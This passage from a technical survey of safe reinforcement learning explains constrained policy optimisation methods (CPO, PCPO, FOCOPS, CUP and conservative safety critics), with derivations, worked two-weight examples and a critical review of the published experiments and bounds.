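which is a step towards higher reward minus priced cost. Substituting this back gives the dual problem, a search over just $\lambda$ and $\eta$. With several cost limits there is one price for each, and a numerical solver finds them. With a single limit the answer has a closed form. Define $q = g^\top H^{-1} g$, $r = g^\top H^{-1} a$ and $s = a^\top H^{-1} a$. If the ordinary trust-region step for reward already satisfies the cost limit, then $\lambda = 0$. If it doesn't, and some other step does, then

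$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - b^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \eta b}{s}.$$

(The proof in the CPO paper leaves out the factor ½ in the trust region, so it has $\delta$ where these formulas have $2\delta$.)

For example, suppose a policy has two weights, with $g = (4, 3)$ and $a = (10, 0)$. Increasing either weight raises the reward, but only increasing the first raises the cost. For simplicity, let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, which limits the step to a length of 1. The cost limit is 25.

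| Current cost return | Step | Price $\lambda$ | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | +5.0 | 23 |
| 19 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.18 | +4.8 | 25 |
| 25 | (0, 1) | 0.40 | +3.0 | 25 |
| 30 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.57 | +0.6 | 25 |
| 37 | (−1, 0) | none | −4.0 | 27 |

When the cost return is 15, the limit does not affect the step. At 19, the plain reward step would exceed the limit, so CPO turns the step towards the second weight and gives up a little reward. At 30, CPO returns to the limit in a single update and still gains some reward. Above 31, even the best permitted step lowers the predicted reward.

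CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in the cost return as it does in primal-dual methods. If the cost return jumps from 15 to 30 between two updates, CPO's multiplier goes from 0 to 0.57 at once.

The middle rows of the table all end at exactly 25. When the limit constrains the step, CPO picks a step whose predicted cost equals the limit, with no margin. If the prediction errors are as likely to be positive as negative, about half of the resulting policies will slightly exceed the limit.

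### From the formula to a program

CPO starts each update by running the current policy for a batch of episodes and using them to estimate $g$, $a$, $H$ and $b$. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight. The network for the four-legged ant in the CPO experiments has roughly 4,500 weights, so $H$ would have about 20 million entries, and inverting it at every update would take a lot of computation. CPO needs only the vectors $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$. It approximates them with the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Hy = g$ and $Hy = a$ iteratively using products of $H$ with vectors.

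The linear and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate at the end of the step. A backtracking line search therefore tests the proposed policy on the original surrogate cost and KL divergence, estimated from the same batch. If the policy fails, the search shortens the step by a constant factor and tests again.

This works well when the current policy is comfortably inside the limit, because a short enough step will pass. It works less well when the current policy is over the limit, because shortening the step keeps the new policy closer to the old one. In the example, taking half the step from 30 would leave the predicted cost return at 27.5.

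### The recovery step

If the cost return is far enough above the limit, no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within it. In the linear model, one update can lower the cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, which is 10 in the example. From a cost return of 37, the limit of 25 is out of reach. CPO then ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as it can:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^\top H^{-1} a}}\ H^{-1} a.$$

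A line search follows here too. The recovery direction follows from the constrained problem, because as the excess grows, the set of permitted steps shrinks to a single point, which is the recovery step. In the example, the best step turns from (0, 1) at a cost return of 25 towards (−1, 0) at 35, where CPO switches to recovery.

Recovery can be slow, because the trust region restricts steps towards safety as much as steps towards reward. Suppose the first policy has a cost return of 120 and each update can reduce it by 10. Nine recovery steps bring it to 30, and a tenth update reaches the limit. Even if every estimate is perfect, the agent collects ten batches with policies above the limit. The CPO paper used batches of 100,000 environment steps for the ant, so ten batches would take a million steps.

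Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, write that CPO's approximations often produce infeasible updates, that the extra recovery steps can waste samples, and that recovery may not always work well in practice. ACPO adds the reward gradient to CPO's recovery direction so that the agent still takes some account of reward while it lowers the cost.

### A safety margin from predicted danger

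Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors to cause violations, so they added a safety factor. They replaced the cost $C$ in the constraint with

$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + \Delta(s,a,s'), \qquad \Delta \ge 0.$$

The extra term $\Delta$ is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network learns this probability from the agent's experience and updates it at every iteration. The paper calls this technique cost shaping. The prediction covered the next 5 steps for the point robot and the next 20 for the others.

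Suppose a robot spends ten steps approaching a hazard, with a predicted risk of 0.3 at each, and then touches it for one step. The true cost is 1, but the approach adds 3 to the shaped cost. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, the shaped cost return is at least as high as the true one, so a policy that meets the limit on $C^+$ also meets it on $C$, however bad the predictions are. But a bad predictor makes the margin unreliable, since it adds nothing where it wrongly predicts no risk.

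Shaping also makes the cost easier to learn from. The predicted risk rises as the agent approaches the hazard, so the agent gets a signal before it enters, even if the original cost appears only inside.

### What near-constraint satisfaction depends on

The bound is guaranteed only if the update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the quantities in that problem are correct, and the problem has a solution. A solution is certain only if the current policy is feasible.

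CPO does not meet the first premise, because it linearises the reward and the cost, replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic, and computes $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$ only approximately. The line search compensates for much of the resulting error. The cost bound requires only that the policy satisfy the surrogate cost limit and the trust region, not that it have the highest reward. If a step passes both tests, an error in its direction mostly lowers the reward.

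The line search doesn't address the second premise, because it tests the new policy on the same, possibly misleading, batch that produced the step. For the robot that occasionally gets stuck in a hazard, the standard error of the estimated cost return is about 12 even with fifty episodes per batch, so policies well above the limit of 25 will regularly appear feasible. If a batch happens to contain no stuck episode, CPO takes the plain reward step. Tangri and Calliess note that CPO's bounds leave out the error from estimating advantages and cost returns.

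The CPO paper's appendix reports a failure of this kind. The cost-advantage estimator has a setting that controls how much it relies on long sequences of observed costs. When those sequences were not discounted, the estimator substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient for the ant and the humanoid, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. The two-weight example suggests why. If CPO estimates $a$ as (20, 0) when it is really (10, 0), it will move the first weight only half as far as needed to lower the cost from 30 to 25, and the cost will end at 27.5. Achiam and colleagues fixed the problem by searching over three values of the setting. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each value would have meant another training run.

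The third premise fails whenever an earlier error, or the first policy, puts the agent above the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) cites bad initialisation and random noise as reasons a CPO-type update may have no feasible solution. The bound itself also allows a new policy to exceed the limit by the slack, after which the next update may have no feasible solution.

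If the update problem still has a solution, the cost bound holds even when the current policy is above the limit. The previous excess does not carry over, because each update measures $b$ again. The paper's separate guarantee on reward does not apply in that case, because it relies on the option of leaving the policy unchanged, which the limit rules out. The cost guarantee does not cover recovery steps, since they do not satisfy the surrogate limit. For these steps, the derivation shows only that the new cost return is at most the predicted one plus the slack, and the prediction already exceeds the limit. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge the same gap in their extension of CPO, which limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Their worst-case bounds cover ordinary updates but not recovery updates.

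CPO therefore keeps a feasible policy close to the limit if its batches are large and its cost estimates are good. It moves an infeasible policy towards the limit at a restricted speed. The theorem alone guarantees much less, because its slack is usually larger than any possible cost.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task, Circle and Gather. The Circle tasks, which include Ant-Circle, used a circle of radius 10 or 15 and a strip 5 or 6 units wide. The best permitted route runs along the edges of the strip and follows the circle only where the two overlap. In Gather, each apple earned a reward of 10 and each bomb incurred a cost of 1. The agents were a point mass with two controls, the ant with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. The humanoid did only the Circle task.

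| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Episodes per update | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | about 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | about 3,300 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 200 | 10 |

The episode counts are calculated from the batch sizes, assuming that episodes run to full length. In Point-Gather, a limit of 0.1 allows an average of one bomb per ten episodes.

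Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limit in these tasks, which confirmed that the limits mattered. CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five. In the two point-mass tasks the cost followed the limit almost exactly, and CPO did not have the spike that the primal-dual baseline showed in Ant-Circle. Achiam and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not report how many updates exceeded the limit or by how much.

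The main curves show the shaped cost $C^+$, except in Point-Gather, where the episodes were too short for shaping to be worthwhile. They are a fair test of whether the algorithm enforces the constraint it is given. But where the shaped cost is at the limit, the true cost is below the limit by the amount of predicted risk, which these curves don't show.

A separate comparison plots the true cost with and without shaping. Shaping generally improved adherence to the limit and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO still nearly met the limit. This is better evidence for the method than the main curves, because it shows that the constrained step was responsible for most of the adherence and the safety margin for the rest.

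The curves are also averages over seeds, so an average at the limit doesn't mean that every iterate was nearly feasible. It could come from ten runs at the limit, or from five above and five below.

The experiments give little evidence about how CPO handles an untrained policy that breaks the limit from the first batch. In Ant-Circle, the primal-dual baseline's cost spiked only once the ant could run, so an untrained ant apparently can't get far enough to leave the strip. The task therefore tests CPO on a different difficulty, which is holding the limit as the agent becomes more capable.

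Later results were mixed. In tests by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, CPO's average cost finished at or below the limit in all eight tasks, though this result covers only the end of training. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reports that Lagrangian methods outperformed CPO on the more varied tasks of Safety Gym, reversing the earlier comparison, and that approximation errors prevented CPO from satisfying the constraints on harder tasks.

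## Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization: improve first, then correct

CPO looks for a single step that satisfies both the trust region and the cost limit, and uses a recovery step when none exists. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update in two. PCPO first takes the best trust-region step for reward, ignoring the cost limit. If the resulting policy would exceed the limit, PCPO then projects it, which means moving to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

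A policy-gradient method from 2007 already used projection to enforce constraints. Achiam and colleagues object that this method could not stop a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. PCPO projects according to predicted cost, so it can correct a step before any episode exceeds the limit.

### The two steps

Let $\pi_{k+1/2}$ be the policy between the two steps. The reward step is an ordinary TRPO update:

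$$\pi_{k+1/2} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The projection then solves

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ D(\pi, \pi_{k+1/2}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $L_C$ is the same surrogate cost that CPO uses. (The paper's projection formula leaves out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the surrogate, but its proof includes it.) The distance $D$ can be the KL divergence, which compares action probabilities, or the $L^2$ norm, which is the straight-line distance between the two sets of network weights.

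For a neural network, PCPO makes the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO, so both steps have closed forms for the weight change $x$. The reward step is

$$x_R = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\ H^{-1} g,$$

and the whole update is

$$x = x_R - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a^\top x_R + b}{a^\top M^{-1} a}\right) M^{-1} a,$$

where $M = H$ for the KL projection and $M$ is the identity matrix for the $L^2$ projection.

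The vector $H^{-1}g$ is the direction that gains the most reward for a given change in behaviour, and the square root scales it to reach the edge of the trust region. The numerator $a^\top x_R + b$ is the predicted excess over the limit after the reward step. If this excess is zero or negative, the maximum is zero and PCPO keeps the reward step unchanged. Otherwise, PCPO moves along $-M^{-1}a$. The denominator is how much cost one unit of this movement removes, so the fraction is the distance needed to reach the limit.

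A PCPO correction therefore ends with the predicted cost exactly at the limit, leaving no margin for error, as does a CPO step that reaches the limit. PCPO also omits CPO's line search, so it never checks the linear prediction against the surrogate before adopting the new policy. When there are several limits, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto each one in turn until the step satisfies them all.

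### CPO and PCPO on the same problem

Suppose a policy has two weights, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Let $g = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that only the first weight affects reward but both affect cost. The table shows the steps for a policy that is 0.2 below the cost limit and for one that is 1.5 above it.

| Excess before | Method | Step | Length | Predicted change in reward | Predicted excess after |
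|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | CPO | (0.90, −0.43) | 1.00 | +0.90 | 0 |
| −0.2 | PCPO | (0.76, −0.32) | 0.82 | +0.76 | 0 |
| 1.5 | CPO (recovery) | (−0.60, −0.80) | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | PCPO | (−0.26, −1.68) | 1.70 | −0.26 | 0 |

From the feasible start, PCPO's reward step is (1, 0), which would raise the cost by 0.6 and exceed the limit by 0.4. The projection subtracts $0.4a$, or (0.24, 0.32), which takes the shortest route back to the limit and ends inside the trust region. CPO also ends at the limit but gains more reward because it continues along the limit to the edge of the trust region. As long as the linear model holds and a permitted step exists, no permitted step gains more reward than CPO's.

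PCPO does better than CPO when the current policy is well above the limit. CPO's recovery step can remove only 1 of the 1.5 units of excess cost, while PCPO removes all 1.5 in one update and gives up less reward. PCPO can do this because the trust region limits only its reward step. The final step has a length of 1.7, so its approximate KL divergence is 1.4, almost three times $\delta$.

CPO would need a second update to reach the limit. If the gradients stayed the same, its two steps would add up to (−0.21, −1.72), almost the same point that PCPO reaches in one step. Between its two steps, CPO collects another batch of episodes with a policy that is still above the limit, which is less safe. But that batch also provides new gradients, so CPO can change direction if the first ones were wrong.

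A long step is risky because the linear prediction may be far off. In the earlier example of the robot just short of a hazard, driving on has a cost advantage of +6, turning away has one of −3, and the policy drives on a third of the time. If one weight sets the log-odds of driving on, the linear model predicts that lowering that weight by 0.1 will reduce the average cost advantage by 0.2, and the true reduction is 0.197. It predicts that lowering the weight by 5 will reduce the average by 10, but the true reduction is 2.97, because even turning away every time would reduce it by only 3.

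The claim that PCPO always has a feasible update holds only in the linear model, where some weight change meets the limit as long as the cost gradient isn't zero. For real policies, there may be no weight change that meets the limit, because action probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. In that case, PCPO takes a long step towards a cost that no policy can achieve.

### What the bounds cover

If the current policy is feasible, PCPO with KL projection has the same one-update cost bound as CPO, because the projected policy stays within $\delta$ of the current policy. The reward step ends within $\delta$ of the current policy, and the projection doesn't increase that distance. In the simplified problem, the permitted policies form a convex set that contains the current policy, and projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it farther from any member of the set. In the example, the projection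 shortened the step from 1 to 0.82.

For an infeasible start, Yang and colleagues prove a new bound. Let $b^+ = \max(0, b)$ be the current excess. Then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \ \le\ d + \frac{\sqrt{2\left(\delta + \dfrac{(b^+)^2}{2\,a^\top H^{-1}a}\right)}\ \gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The only change is that $\delta$ becomes $\delta + (b^+)^2/(2a^\top H^{-1}a)$. The extra term is the KL divergence of a step that returns straight to the limit. In the example, it raises $\delta$ from 0.5 to 1.625, which makes the slack 1.8 times as large.

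If a trust-region step can lower the cost by at most $c$, the enlarged $\delta$ equals $\delta\,(1 + (b^+/c)^2)$. In the earlier example, the first policy has a cost return of 120, the limit is 25 and each update can remove 10. The excess of 95 is 9.5 times what one step can remove, so the enlarged $\delta$ is about 91 times the original and the slack is almost ten times as large.

This bound covers a case for which the CPO paper has no guarantee of returning to the limit, but it doesn't make PCPO's correction safer in the worst case. In the example, the excess is at most 0.5 plus the ordinary slack after CPO's recovery step, and at most 1.8 times the ordinary slack after PCPO's step, assuming the same $\varepsilon_C$. PCPO's bound is lower only if the ordinary slack is below about 0.6, and in practice the slack usually exceeds any possible cost.

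The derivation also assumes that the policy exceeds the cost limit only slightly. It approximates the KL divergence of the correction with a quadratic and drops another term by assuming the policies are close together. These approximations are least accurate when a policy is far above the limit, which is when fast recovery would help most.

The paper states a matching bound on lost reward, which is less secure. Its proof assumes that the update does not lower the predicted reward. That holds for KL projection from a feasible start, but in the infeasible example the predicted reward fell by 0.26. The bound itself can fail in a one-step task. There $\gamma = 0$, so the slack is zero and the bound implies that reward never falls. But a policy that exceeds the cost limit by choosing a high-reward, high-cost action too often has to give up reward to get back to the limit.

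### KL or L2 projection

From a feasible start, the KL projection cannot lower the reward to first order. The same geometry that keeps the new policy in the trust region gives

$$g^\top x \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{g^\top H^{-1}g}{2\delta}}\ x^\top H x \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $g^\top x$ is the predicted change in reward. For the $L^2$ projection, the corresponding inequality concerns $g^\top H^{-1}x$, which is not the change in reward and can have the opposite sign.

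Suppose $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so the second weight hardly affects the policy's behaviour. Let $g = (1, 0.1)$, $a = (0.707, 0.707)$, $b = 0$ and $\delta = 1$. The reward step is (1, 10), because the trust region allows much more movement in the second weight. This step would exceed the cost limit by 7.8.

The KL projection makes most of its correction in the second weight, where movement changes behaviour least. It subtracts (0.11, 10.89) and arrives at (0.89, −0.89), with a predicted gain in reward of 0.80. The $L^2$ projection treats the two weights alike, subtracting 5.5 from each to arrive at (−4.5, 4.5). There, reward is predicted to fall by 4.05, more than undoing the improvement. The final step also has an approximate KL divergence of 10, ten times $\delta$, even though the policy started at the limit. PCPO's cost bounds are for KL projection and do not cover this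 step.

The example contradicts part of the paper's convergence theorem. According to the theorem, $L^2$ projection improves the objective if the largest singular value of $H$ is at most 1 and the step is short enough relative to the curvature of the reward. Here the largest singular value is 1, and if the reward is linear, it has no curvature, so every step length qualifies. Yet the reward falls. The proof goes wrong where it uses $g^\top H^{-1}x$ to bound $g^\top x$. In the example, the first is 40.5 and the second is −4.05.

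The two projections also stop at different points. At the cost limit, KL projection stops changing the policy when the reward gradient $g$ points in the same direction as the cost gradient $a$. Any small step that gained reward would then also raise the cost, which is the usual condition for a constrained optimum. $L^2$ projection stops when $H^{-1}g$ points in the direction of $a$, where the policy may still be able to gain reward without raising its cost. However, KL projection can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Yang and colleagues construct a two-variable problem in which it does, while $L^2$ projection keeps reaching higher values.

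In three tasks tested by Yang and colleagues, reward tended to fluctuate under $L^2$ projection and rose more steadily under KL projection. This fits the example, in which an $L^2$ correction destroys reward. They give a similar explanation, that the $L^2$ correction is poorly aligned with the reward step because it does not use the Fisher matrix.

The ranking was often reversed for cost. The $L^2$ version accumulated less cost in every task except the two simplest, because it needs only the cost gradient $a$. The KL version also needs $H^{-1}a$, which PCPO approximates with ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method. When some weights affect behaviour far more than others, ten iterations can leave a large error. In one traffic task, the KL version incurred more cost than TRPO, which ignores the limit. Doubling the iterations to 20 reduced the error and the cost.

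### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four types of task. They took Circle and Gather from the CPO paper and ran each with a point mass and an ant. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights in a road network and earns reward for throughput, but no light should stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, the agent steers autonomous vehicles through a merge, and human-driven cars should not move slowly for more than 10 seconds.

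| Task | Cost limit | Environment steps per update | Baselines shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point circle | 5 | 50,000 | CPO, TRPO, primal-dual, fixed multiplier |
| Point gather | 0.1 | 50,000 | CPO, TRPO, primal-dual, fixed multiplier |
| Ant circle | 10 | 100,000 | CPO, TRPO |
| Ant gather | 0.2 | 100,000 | CPO, TRPO |
| Grid | 0 | 10,000 | CPO, TRPO |
| Bottleneck | 0 | 25,000 | CPO, TRPO |

The experiments used five runs of each method, with $\delta = 10^{-4}$ throughout. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that PCPO had on average more than 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward, and that it was the only algorithm to learn constraint-satisfying policies in every task. However, CPO was the only other constrained method shown in four of the six tasks, so those tasks provide no evidence against Lagrangian methods.

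In the two point tasks, the primal-dual baseline optimized reward too cautiously, and its cost fluctuated, especially in point circle. A fixed multiplier earned slightly more reward and nearly met the limit, but finding a good value took considerable effort. Yang and colleagues claim that PCPO needs no hyperparameter tuning. It has no multiplier or multiplier learning rate to set, but users must still choose a step size and a projection. Yang and colleagues also used different settings for estimating cost advantages in different tasks.

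The largest ratios come from comparing PCPO with CPO at equal reward, where PCPO had 66 times less violation in point circle and 15 times less in point gather. "Violation" here means cumulative cost, including cost that the limit allows. The comparison measures the cost each method accumulates before reaching a given level of reward, so slow learning counts against a method even if it stays within the limit.

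This effect can be large. Suppose the limit is 5, and one method reaches the chosen reward after 10 updates with a cost return of 4 at each, while another takes 200 updates with a cost return of 5 at each. Their summed cost returns are 40 and 1,000, a ratio of 25, although neither method exceeded the limit. The published ratios are therefore relevant to someone who wants a certain level of performance with the least total harm, but they don't measure how many updates exceeded the limit, or by how much.

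The step size may also have favoured PCPO. The largest cost reduction in a CPO recovery step is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-4}$ cuts that reduction to a tenth. A policy that needed ten updates to bring its cost from 120 to 25 would then need 95 updates. PCPO's correction does not shrink, because $\delta$ limits only its reward step. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO's cost followed the limit almost exactly in both point tasks, so the later gap is probably partly due to the experimental setup.

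Three further tests varied the conditions:

- With a cost limit of zero and a smaller safe area, PCPO with KL projection was the only method to satisfy the constraint with the highest reward. CPO needed more recovery steps. The $L^2$ version had highly variable cost in point circle and settled on a poor policy in point gather.
- With 1% of the original data, or 500 steps per update, reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both.
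- With $\delta = 0.01$, removing CPO's line search made its reward more variable. It also learned to satisfy the constraint slightly faster, perhaps because the search usually shortens the step.

These results support the claim that PCPO recovers faster than CPO when steps are small. They are weaker evidence that PCPO is better in general. Zhang and colleagues, who developed a rival method in the same year, point out that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO even in the paper that introduced it.

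### Projection without second-order steps: FOCOPS and CUP

PCPO still depends on $H$, so it inherits CPO's approximation errors and much of its computation. Two related methods split the update into two steps but use only ordinary gradients. One is First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), by Zhang, Vuong and Ross.

FOCOPS starts with the same problem as CPO but searches over all possible policies, including ones that the neural network cannot represent. If the current policy is feasible, the best update has the form

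$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\ \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $a$ is an action again, $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in advantage affect the policy. An action becomes more likely if its reward advantage exceeds $\lambda$ times its cost advantage.

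Suppose that for the robot near the hazard, the reward advantage is +2 for driving on and −1 for turning away. With $\tau = 1.5$ and a penalty weight of zero, the probability of driving on rises from 33% to 79%. With a penalty weight of 0.5, it falls to 16% instead.

The second step of FOCOPS trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ by using gradient descent to reduce the average KL divergence between them. This is also a projection, but onto the policies that the network can represent, whereas PCPO projects onto the policies that meet the limit. The first step of FOCOPS has already accounted for the cost. The CPO-style bound that Zhang and colleagues cite applies to $\pi^*$, so it doesn't cover any error the network makes in imitating $\pi^*$.

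Calculating the exact multiplier $\lambda$ and temperature $\tau$ would take a lot of computation, so the program keeps $\tau$ fixed and updates $\lambda$ with the primal-dual rule. FOCOPS can therefore have the same delay as a Lagrangian method. In the swimmer task, the first policy broke the limit, and the multiplier had to rise over several updates before the policy met it.

Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six robots with speed limits and on two Circle tasks, using ten random seeds for each. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO in all eight tasks, for example 966 compared with 391 in Ant-Circle. Its average cost at the end of training was within the limit in six tasks and slightly above it in two: 25.3 for the swimmer, where the limit was 24.5, and 152.4 for the half-cheetah, where the limit was 152.0. They did not compare FOCOPS with PCPO.

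CUP, or Constrained Update Projection, is closer to PCPO. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, first improve reward with PPO's clipped objective. They then look for the policy nearest to the result, measured by KL divergence, that meets the cost limit. Unlike PCPO, CUP does not linearise the limit and solve for the correction in one go. It minimises

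$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\text{predicted cost} - d\big)$$

by gradient descent, and updates $\lambda$ with the primal-dual rule. The projection thus becomes a small Lagrangian problem inside each update.

In the theoretical version, the predicted cost includes a penalty on distance from the current policy, like the one in the strict version of CPO. This penalty gives the update a safety margin, although the paper's summary table of the implementation leaves it out. Unlike CPO's worst-case bound, CUP's also accounts for how practical programs estimate advantages. But with the estimator's usual settings, the bound includes a factor that grows with the number of states. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so the bound puts no limit on its cost.

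In all five of the paper's simulated robot tasks, CUP's average cost over the last 500 training iterations was below the limit. PCPO's was 174.8 in the ant task, where the limit was 103. These results come from CUP's developers, who were comparing PCPO with their own method.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method with the same acronym. It has no projection step. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the predicted cost approaches the limit from below, and it adds an exploration bonus near the limit. A score for "PCPO" in a paper from 2025 or later may therefore refer to either method.

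## Conservative safety critics: overestimating the chance of failure

With CPO and PCPO, a robot that has learned dangerous behavior keeps it until the next policy update. CSC can prevent some of the resulting failures before then, because it checks each action before the robot takes it. The check uses a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability of a later failure if the robot takes a given action in a given state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the critic to overestimate this probability, so that its errors lead the robot to reject safe actions rather than take dangerous ones.

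The policy update also uses the critic to compute cost advantages, and it combines a trust region with a Lagrange multiplier. CSC is therefore close to TRPO-Lagrangian with a pessimistic cost critic and an action filter added.

### The critic's loss

An ordinary critic learns by moving its estimates towards a target $y$. If an action leads straight to failure, the target is 1. Otherwise it is $\gamma$ times the critic's current estimate for the next state and an action the policy might take there. Each update is called a backup, and repeated backups carry information about a failure to the earlier actions that led to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the CSC experiments, a failure 100 steps away counts as 0.37 instead of 1, so even a perfectly trained critic would understate distant risks.

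Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method for learning from a fixed set of data. A critic trained on fixed data tends to overrate actions that the data rarely contain, because no experience corrects its estimates. CQL lowers the estimated reward of those actions. For risk, the cautious error is to estimate too high, so CSC reverses the sign of the term. Its loss is

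$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\beta}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

$D$ is the store of past experience, $\beta$ is the distribution of actions in it, and $\pi$ is the current policy. $\alpha$ is the weight of the conservative term, not a learning rate. The squared term pulls each estimate towards its target. The conservative term raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy takes and lowers that of actions in the data. The increase and decrease cancel for any action that is equally common under the policy and in the data.

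### Which actions the critic overrates

We can work out the size of the bias if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. For one state, the part of the loss that depends on the entry for action $a$ is

$$\alpha\,(\beta-\pi)\,Q + \tfrac12\,\beta\,(Q-y)^2,$$

where $\beta$ and $\pi$ are the two probabilities of that action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

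The critic overestimates the risk of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, and underestimates the risk of actions it takes less often.

Suppose a robot near a hazard drove on in 80% of the stored cases and turned away in 20%, while its current policy chooses each action half the time. Driving on has a 10% chance of an immediate fatal crash, and turning away is safe. Assume for now that nothing dangerous lies further ahead, and let $\alpha = 0.5$, as in the CSC experiments.

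| | Driving on | Turning away |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, $\beta$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share under the policy, $\pi$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True risk | 0.10 | 0 |
| Error from the conservative term | −0.19 | +0.75 |
| Estimated risk | −0.09 | 0.75 |

The average error under the policy is +0.28, so the critic is pessimistic on average. In general this average equals

$$\alpha \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\beta(a))^2}{\beta(a)},$$

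which is never negative. But the estimate for driving on is too low, and the critic ranks the dangerous action as the safer of the two. The underestimate can be as large as $\alpha$, for an action that the policy has stopped taking altogether.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the failure probability. The example supports this on average over the policy's actions, which is also how they describe the original CQL guarantee. However, the bound does not hold for every action, and the action filter tests actions individually.

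The bias also depends on how familiar an action is, not how dangerous it is. It raises the critic's estimated chance of failure for anything the policy has recently started to do more often, including a newly learned way of avoiding a hazard. If the early data come from a policy that failed often, the bias favours the actions that policy preferred, although the squared term counteracts this by fitting the critic to the recorded failures.

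### Repeated backups

The targets contain the critic's own estimates, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states before it. Suppose that nothing in the environment is dangerous and that every state has the same action shares as in the example. Without a cap, the average overestimate would grow to about 28, which is 0.28 divided by $1-\gamma$. The CSC program caps the estimates at 1, so they settle at 0.61 for driving on and 1 for turning away, although the true risk of both is zero.

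A much smaller mismatch can have a similar effect. If all the data came from the previous policy, one step of the usual trust-region size, $\delta = 0.01$, would produce an average overestimate of about 0.01 per backup. If this happened in every state, the overestimates would add up to about 1. A neural network will not match these numbers exactly, because an error in one state also affects its estimates for similar states, and because training takes small gradient steps instead of minimising the loss completely.

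A critic that rates almost everything as dangerous gives little help in choosing between actions. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues) criticises existing methods for producing overly conservative policies or diffuse cost estimates that weaken the policy gradient. The paper's critic adjusts how conservative it is according to its uncertainty.

### The action filter

CSC sets a risk threshold from the failures in the previous batch of episodes. If $\hat V_C$ is the share of those episodes that ended in failure, the threshold is

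$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C).$$

In each state, the agent samples an action from its policy and executes it if $Q_C(s,a) \le \epsilon$. Otherwise it samples again. If the critic's risk estimates are far too high, every action could fail this test and the robot would stop for good, so the program allows at most 100 attempts. If all 100 fail, the natural fallback is to execute the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk.

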